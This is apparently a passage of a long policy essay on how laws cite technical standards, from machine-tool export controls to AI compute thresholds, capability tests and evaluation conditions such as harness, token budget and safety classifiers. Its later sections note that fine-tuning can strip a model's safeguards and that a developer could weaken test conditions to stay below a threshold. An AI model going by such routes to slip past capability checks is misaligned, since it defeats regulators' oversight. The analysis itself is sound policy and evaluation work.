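An exporter can break the law by misreading a definition in a document that the law does not reproduce. For example, a dealer might calculate a machine's UPR as 0.95 μm, when the correct figure under clause 3.21 is 0.85 μm, and ship it without a licence. In the United States, the government can impose civil fines for such a mistake without proving intent, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

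### The US rules and the Commerce Control List

US agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under section 552(a) of title 5 of the US Code, a document that an agency merely cites counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register approves its incorporation by reference. If a document should have met these conditions and did not, the government cannot enforce it against someone who had no "actual and timely notice" of its contents.

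Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits approval of an incorporation by reference to one edition of the standard and excludes future revisions, so an agency cannot use this procedure for an undated reference. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online version of the Code, also requires the agency to use the words "incorporated by reference" and give the standard's title, date, edition and publisher. The final rule must state under the heading DATES that the Director of the Federal Register has approved the incorporation.

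An agency can cite a standard that people have to buy, but under the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), it must describe in the introduction to its rule what it did to make the material "reasonably available." The Office introduced this requirement after Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia University, and others petitioned it to define the phrase. In his comments on the petition, Strauss (2012) regretted that the Office's questions made it look hostile to the request.

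It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has followed this procedure for the standards in the Commerce Control List. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) cites the machine-tool standard with the words "according to ISO 230/2 (2006)", followed by "or national equivalents". That wording omits the standard's title and the words "incorporated by reference", though an agency can give those details elsewhere in its regulations. It is still hard to see how the Director could approve "national equivalents", which have no stated title, date or publisher.

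The Bureau would have a weak argument that it does not need approval because the standard only defines a term, since nobody can work out whether a machine needs a licence without that definition. The special status of export controls does not help the Bureau much either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from most of the US law on administrative procedure, including the usual public comment period, but not from section 552.

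If the Bureau has no approval, an exporter facing a penalty could argue that it had no notice of the test. That argument would probably fail for a machine-tool builder that had used ISO 230-2 for years, but a dealer in second-hand machines who had never seen the standard would have a better chance.

### Who makes the law when the edition changes

The usual objection to an undated reference is that it delegates lawmaking to a private body. Voters can remove a government that sets a bad limit, but not an ISO committee. In criminal law, an undated reference also raises a concern about fair warning, because an exporter could become liable on the day a new edition came out, without any government announcing a change.

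Defenders of undated references reply that the legislature chose to follow the standard and can stop at any time. They can add that a committee of engineers is better than a parliament at revising a test, and that the government still sets the threshold. The last point is less convincing for a test method than for a vocabulary standard, because a new formula can move the threshold, as the 1997 formula would have.

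If a control list cites a dated edition of a standard, officials can read the whole text before they adopt it, so the objection to delegation largely disappears. Some delegation may remain, because a government that cites the 1988 edition of ISO 230-2 also accepts, unread, future editions of the standards that edition refers to.

A law could also adopt new editions of a standard only after a public authority has accepted them. The EU does something similar with "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support EU product laws. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirements.

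Officials accept a standard late in the process, after its drafters have made most of the choices. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns the earlier drafting stage. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, directed the request at the Commission rather than the standards bodies, presumably because those bodies are private organisations outside her remit.

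### Paying to read the law

An exporter usually has to buy the standard that determines whether a machine needs a licence, and the edition cited may no longer be current. ISO lists the 2006 edition of ISO 230-2 as withdrawn, and some nuclear controls still cite the 1988 edition. Standards bodies say they need sales income to fund their work. Critics answer that people should not have to pay to find out what the law requires.

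The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a very similar citation in 2022, in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20). EU law limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, measured by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the test machines leave open the tiny filter holes that smokers cover with their lips and fingers, so the results are too low. It also objected that the public could not read the ISO standards without paying.

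The Court upheld the citation. It held that ISO standards which the EU has made mandatory bind the general public only if the EU publishes them in the Official Journal, but that they can bind companies with access to the official text through national standards bodies. By this reasoning, a machine-tool builder would be unlikely to avoid a licence requirement by objecting to the price of ISO 230-2. It is less clear whether the requirement would bind a private person selling one used machine.

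Two years later, the Court ruled on the right to read such documents, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned both the judgment and the refusal. In Kanevskaia's summary of the result, in *Is it really all about the money*, harmonised standards form part of EU law and should be freely accessible.

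The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC read the judgment narrowly. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), they say it leaves copyright intact and only requires disclosure under the EU's law on access to documents. A Commission official took a broader view at a hearing in March 2026, saying that under the Court's rulings standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to a summary by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. The narrow reading is closer to what the Court decided, because the Court did not rule on whether copyright protects the standards.

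The right of access to the Commission's documents is also limited to documents the Commission holds. When an applicant asked for a group of standards, the European Commission (2025) pointed to a web page where people can read them after logging in. For one of them, EN ISO 14020:2001 on environmental labels, it held only the cover and foreword in English.

Unlike the toy standards, ISO 230-2 is cited directly in the EU's dual-use regulation and not as a harmonised standard. The case for free access seems at least as strong, because an exporter has to classify a machine by the test in the list, while a toy maker can usually show that a toy is safe in another way. But the 2024 judgment does not decide the point, and ISO is resisting a wide interpretation of it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, sued the European Commission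 in December 2024. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the European Commission should have consulted them and assessed international standards separately from harmonised ones. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reported that the regulation would guarantee free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law. ISO wrote ISO 230-2 for industry, not at the EU's request, so an exporter might still have to buy it. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to the proposal.

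### The American copyright cases

In the United States, the argument has been about copying. ASTM, a non-profit body that publishes technical standards, and two other standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. Public.Resource.Org's defence was "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

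In 2018, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back for a closer look at fair use. It observed that copying an incorporated standard is easier to justify when the standard directly sets out legal obligations than when it is a mere reference with no direct effect on anyone's conduct. ISO 230-2 falls between these two kinds, though probably closer to the first, because its formula determines whether an exporter needs a licence.

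The D.C. Circuit ruled for Public.Resource.Org in 2023. The Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* describes the decision as holding that non-commercial publication of incorporated standards is fair use. The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, or that ASTM or the government must give copies away. Mass Law Blog stresses that the decision rested on the facts of one non-profit's website, and argues that the court underestimated the economic harm to standards bodies.

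Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, went further in April 2026. UpCodes, a for-profit company, had posted ten ASTM standards on its building-code website. The 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places have adopted as law, cites all ten. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court found that the company's fair-use defence would probably succeed. It accepted that UpCodes had to copy whole standards, including the non-mandatory parts, because those parts can help readers understand the mandatory ones.

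The decision was preliminary. The court refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down before trial, but said it lacked information about the harm to ASTM's sales. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and it was unclear whether free copies of old editions reduced sales of new ones. It would be similarly unclear for the 1988 edition of ISO 230-2, which few people need except to comply with export controls.

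Rights-holders reject the court's reasoning, and the Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of the copying. The objection has some force, because a builder reads the UpCodes copy for the same instructions as the ASTM original. The public would also be harmed if lost sales left ASTM unable to keep its standards up to date, as the court acknowledged. To provide free access without this risk, a government could pay the standards body for a licence to publish the clauses it cites.

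### "Or national equivalents"

The Bureau of Industry and Security added "or national equivalents" to the US machine-tool entry in 2013 to match Wassenaar's text. The same rule cut the accuracy limit for turning machines from 4.5 to 3.0 μm, which exporters were much more likely to notice than the new wording.

The phrase is sensibly meant to let exporters use local versions of ISO standards, which national standards bodies publish under their own numbers and often in their own languages. The British version, BS ISO 230-2:2014+A1:2016, is identical to the ISO text with its 2016 amendment.

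The risk is that two states accept different tests and disagree about whether the same machine needs a licence. Suppose that at an axis's worst position the standard deviation is 0.2 μm forwards and 0.3 μm backwards, and the control limit is 0.9 μm. Under ISO 230-2:2014, the unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR) is four times the smaller deviation, or 0.8 μm, so the machine needs a licence. Under the German guideline VDI/DGQ 3441, the result is six times the average of the two deviations, or 1.5 μm, so the machine does not need one.

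This is not evidence that any government accepts the guideline for export controls, but the phrase alone does not exclude the guideline or specify who decides whether a test is equivalent. ISO and the IEC already classify national versions of their standards as "identical", "modified" or "not equivalent". A regime could remove the ambiguity by accepting only identical versions, or by publishing a list of the national standards its members accept.

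### From a regime list to a treaty

Wassenaar's lists bind exporters only once governments write them into national law, which takes time. The member states agreed on changes in December 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) brought changes from that meeting into US rules the following October. A government that dislikes a cited test can leave it out of its national list without breaking a treaty, though other members may complain.

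If a treaty annex cited the standard, using a different test could put a state in breach of international law. Other parties could demand an explanation or, if the treaty allowed it, take the dispute to a court or tribunal. "National equivalents" would then need a precise definition. In most countries, the standard would still bind exporters only through national legislation, but some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly. In those countries, the problem of access would arise as soon as the treaty took effect.

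Changing the cited edition could also become harder, since amending a treaty often requires each party to ratify the new text. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If its Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved. This kind of procedure lets the parties update a dated reference without letting a standards body change the treaty.

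MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, names its standard for testing sulphur in fuel only in a footnote. The binding text limits the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.50% by mass in most waters, and defines sulphur content by a test under "a standard acceptable to the Organization", meaning the International Maritime Organization. The footnote identifies that standard as ISO 8754:2003. The governments in the Organization can therefore accept a new test without amending the treaty, but they must also check that the new test does not change the limit in effect.

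## What legal definitions of AI models measure today

None of the main laws on advanced AI cites a test the way MARPOL's footnote does for sulphur. Most avoid the need for one by counting the computation a developer used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. Training runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

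The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, keeps this original figure. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), fines for breaking these rules became possible on 2 August 2026.

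The limit in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Developers of models above this limit must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies the definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

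Both states add a second threshold based on revenue. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York first planned to use spending on computation but switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 has a revenue test too. Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it, but it measures the company rather than the model, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the most capable model in the world and stay below the threshold.

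For a few months, the US export-control list also covered AI models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091 for the parameters, or "weights", of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exemption for weights that anyone can download. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the control never had a practical effect.

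Some draft treaties set much lower limits because they aim to stop development, not just to supervise it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require governments to monitor those above 10²².

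### Two ways to count

A developer can work out the number of operations from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. For most large language models, the calculation from the design is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. Each token passes forward through the model, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Together they make six.

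Meta has published enough about one of its models, Llama 3.1 405B, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is therefore above the EU's threshold and below California's.

The other formula in the European Commission's guidelines is

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the time in seconds for which they ran. H is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a utilization of 38 to 43%. At 40%, the result is

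(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵

This is about 16% higher than the first result. One likely reason is that the chip-hours include interruptions, while the utilization figure describes periods when training was running normally.

Each method has its own source of error. Chipmakers advertise a speed for sparse matrices that is twice the ordinary speed. If a developer counting from chips multiplies that speed by a utilization figure based on the ordinary one, the total will be twice what it should be.

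The first formula fails for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If all the parameters are counted, the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's threshold. The correct count is 37 billion, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below it. The European Commission recommends the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

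Neither method requires running the finished model. The count resembles the calculated ratings for computers and chips in this respect, but it ignores the length of the numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 64-bit one.

### The margin of error

Providers in the EU may estimate computation by any method, as long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is above the threshold. Even so, the duty to notify the Commission depends on the estimate, and a provider whose estimate is below the threshold only has to keep monitoring its use of computation.

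Wassenaar's rule for machine tools also compares the result directly with the limit, but it sets no limit on uncertainty. The Commission improves on this by capping uncertainty at 30%, although the provider decides whether it has met the cap. In its guidelines, the Commission also asks providers to report the total to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports.

A margin of this size is probably acceptable because the models that regulators care about most are well above the threshold. It would matter more under a treaty that banned training above a fixed limit, since a developer could use the margin to exceed that limit by nearly a third.

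### What goes into the total

In the EU, the total includes the computation used for all activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialised data. It also covers the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

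Computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count toward the total, because providers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies. If the developer publishes the data, the total falls to 8 × 10²⁴ and the presumption no longer applies. Few companies would give away valuable data for this reason, but the model would be equally capable in both cases.

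Providers can also leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training. The definitions in California and New York are much shorter. They include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications" but do not mention synthetic data, so two honest developers could reach different totals for the same model.

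The most important omission in the EU rules concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model's official total includes the computation the larger model uses to generate private training data, but not the far greater amount used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of the larger model's ability while its official total stays low. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended definition drops that clause.

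### When somebody else fine-tunes the model

A company that modifies another company's model may have legal duties of its own. The European Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that fine-tuned a model of Llama's size with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would thus become a provider only if it did not know the original total, which gives it a reason to find out.

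California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have set a fixed limit, covering models that a developer made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large model probably falls outside the definition.

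The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach its one-third limit. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a specialised skill without much computation.

### Capability in the AI Act

The legal test in the AI Act is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses computation only as a proxy for these capabilities. Article 51 calls for evaluating them with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but does not name any.

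The definition is relative, and the Commission says it does not refer to a fixed level. A machine-tool entry written the same way would cover any machine as good as the best on the market. An older machine could then leave the list because competitors had improved, even though it could still make the same parts. A relative definition suits a law about the leading models, but it would not suit an export control on a particular danger well.

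A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to rebut the presumption. It must supply the evidence, which may include actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the classification depends on what the model can do.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and the number of users. According to a preliminary answer from the Commission, autonomy and access to tools can be decisive for models that work as agents. The annex does not specify how to measure autonomy or how much weight each criterion has, so two officials could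 apply it correctly to the same model and reach different conclusions.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have written more specific capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level.

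Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers helping better-resourced teams make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

These definitions are much more informative about the danger than a count of operations, but they do not specify exactly what quantity to measure. For CB-1, an evaluator would have to decide how much help is "significant", and whether to compare the model with a textbook, a search engine or an older model. The companies run many tests and publish results, but neither definition ties the threshold to one fixed procedure and pass mark.

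| Definition | Test method | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | Any estimate within 30% | The provider |
| AI Act, high-impact capabilities | None specified | The Commission, or the provider if it is above 10²⁵ |
| SB 53 and RAISE, 10²⁶ operations | None specified | The developer |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | No single fixed test | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | No single fixed test | Anthropic |

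California gives company thresholds some legal force. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not follow its own framework. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes an undated reference to a document that the regulated company writes, which is weaker than an undated reference to an ISO standard, although the public can at least see the change.

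### The argument over computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for measuring the computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate the total before training begins, outsiders can check it against the chips and electricity used, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. The paper proposes using the total as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and argues that it should not determine the necessary safeguards by itself.

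SB 53 comes close to writing these reasons into law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does badly on the first criterion, because developers can't test a model before they train it. Forecasts from smaller models help, but some abilities are hard to predict.

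The main objection to compute thresholds is that the link between computation and capability keeps changing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the AI Act's technologically neutral approach. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, 2025) cites distillation and reinforcement learning as further developments that undermine operation counts.

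Critics agree that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is out of date, but whether it should rise or fall depends on the aim of the regulation. As computation gets cheaper, more developers pass the threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. This is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models. But if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall, because better training methods let developers reach that level with less computation.

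Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities in February 2026 but had not committed to an update as of April.

Supporters of capability thresholds want the duties to depend directly on how dangerous a model is. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky proposes that a company decide in advance which safeguards it must have if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. Cheaper training would not affect such a threshold. But a company could avoid a costly safeguard by testing carelessly, just as an exporter of machine tools can avoid needing a licence by measuring them poorly.

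Combining a computation threshold with capability benchmarks seems most sensible, and the AI Act already provides for this. Under Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with such benchmarks. According to Bertuzzi, experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported both a revised threshold and a way for providers to rebut it.

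A filter based on computation can still miss a capable model such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported results comparable to leading models at the time, but used only about a third of the EU's threshold for training computation. The Commission would have to designate such a model under Annex XIII, and it would need agreed tests of capability to do so consistently. Those tests may take some time, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that, according to an internal note, the Commission had lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk.

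## Fixing the AI system under test and the conditions of the test

Unlike a machine tool, which is tested fully assembled, an AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing on its own. To attempt a task, it needs a harness, the software that passes it the task, supplies tools and keeps a record of earlier steps. It also needs a limit on time or money, and may run with or without filters that block dangerous requests. A capability test for the AI Act or an export control would have to fix all of these and the model version, because changing any of them can move a score across a threshold.

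### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems. The games come without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

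With the Standard harness, the model carries only the notes it writes down from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software condenses the conversation when it grows long. The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
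|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law applied to models that score 80% or more, it would cover Astra at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter and at none with the Standard harness. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 percentage points with the Standard harness and by 3 with the Provider Adapter. People writing a test protocol could not assume that more effort means a higher score, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little under the Standard harness.

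OpenAI had objected to the official harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

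OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which allows a fair comparison. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness is better for ranking models and OpenAI's product settings are better for finding out what customers can do with them. Information about what customers can do is more useful for a law about danger.

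OpenAI favoured the more generous harness when it was defending a product's reputation, but if a high score led to a licence requirement, a developer would have a reason to recommend the plainer one, much as an exporter can gain from a careless measurement. A regulator could hold developers to the best result they advertise. OpenAI gives the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement for Astra, so it would find it hard to tell a licensing office that the true figure was 62.7%. The computer rules already hold manufacturers to the claims in their brochures.

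Anyone reporting a score should also name the harness used. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. This mistake is like comparing the accuracy of two machine tools measured under different editions of ISO 230-2.

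### The budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on when the test stops. Epoch AI, a research institute, assembled 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

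Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. The model solved five problems across all attempts. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617, so a $300 limit would have excluded all of them. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The larger budget helped only a little, since the model failed on the other 63 problems, most of which it attempted two to five times.

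Costs also vary between attempts at the same problem. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. A $200 limit would have stopped two of the attempts before they solved it, assuming the model had worked the same way under the tighter limit.

Money is an awkward unit for a test budget because enforcing the limit requires knowing the model's prices. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so their software calculated costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. The researchers corrected the score by excluding a solution that had actually cost $405. But they could not correct the budget display given to the model during the test, which showed about $140 remaining when the model had already spent $300.

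A dollar limit would have a more basic fault in a legal test, because the developer sets the price. A developer that doubled its price would halve the work that $300 buys, which might keep its model below the threshold. A price cut would have the opposite effect. In either case the test would in effect change without any decision by the regulator, as it can when a rule makes an undated reference to a standard.

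A limit in tokens avoids this problem, but it is still not quite the same for every model, because models divide text differently and a large one performs more calculations per token. Counting the calculations would be fairer, but an outside laboratory cannot do that for a model that runs on the developer's computers.

The best evidence on the size of the token budget comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than most published tests allow. The table shows the average gain across six models.

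| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

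The budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled, so the small gain there is weak evidence of what a much larger budget would do. HealthBench is more informative, because 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved by a typical model.

Larger budgets greatly improve results on cyberattack tasks, but they don't help with every security task. On a set of 71 security challenges, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget improved results on Cybench, a set of attack challenges, but made no meaningful difference on a benchmark of defensive investigations.

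There may be no natural point at which to stop raising an agent's token allowance. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four AI agents kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although each increase helped less. The harness can also cause a plateau. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent with a standard harness stopped improving as its allowance of tool calls grew, while an agent that could see how many calls it had left kept improving. A tester who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

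McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single score. Lawmakers would still have to pick a point on the curve, and they could base it on the kind of actor that concerns them. A few hundred dollars per task would represent an ordinary criminal's budget, and hundreds of thousands would represent a government's. The chosen budget would need regular review. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study stopped improving at low budgets, whereas the newer ones generally made use of larger budgets. A limit that was generous in 2025 would therefore increasingly understate what later models can do.

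The protocol must also specify what feedback the model receives during a task. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points when they received no feedback and by 25.2 points when the software told them whether each answer was correct. Feedback is realistic for someone breaking into a computer, who can see whether the attack worked, but less so for a novice growing a pathogen, who might wait weeks for an ambiguous result.

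### Safeguards, tools and the internet

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two products with identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

Testing a model with or without its safeguards can determine the result. When Anthropic tested the previous version, Fable 5, its safeguards prevented it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model with those safeguards lifted, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

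Most of this difference comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. In ordinary use, when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic turned off this fallback for its cyber tests and blocked the responses instead. A tester who left it on would have reported a score for Fable 5 that partly measured Opus 4.8.

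AISI asks developers to disable the classifiers for its cyber tests and has also given models access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says the aim is to measure the most a model can do, in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It adds that the public does not get models in this form. The approach suits AISI's purpose of finding risks early, because classifiers can fail and someone may steal the weights.

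Whether a legal test should follow AISI depends on what the law controls.

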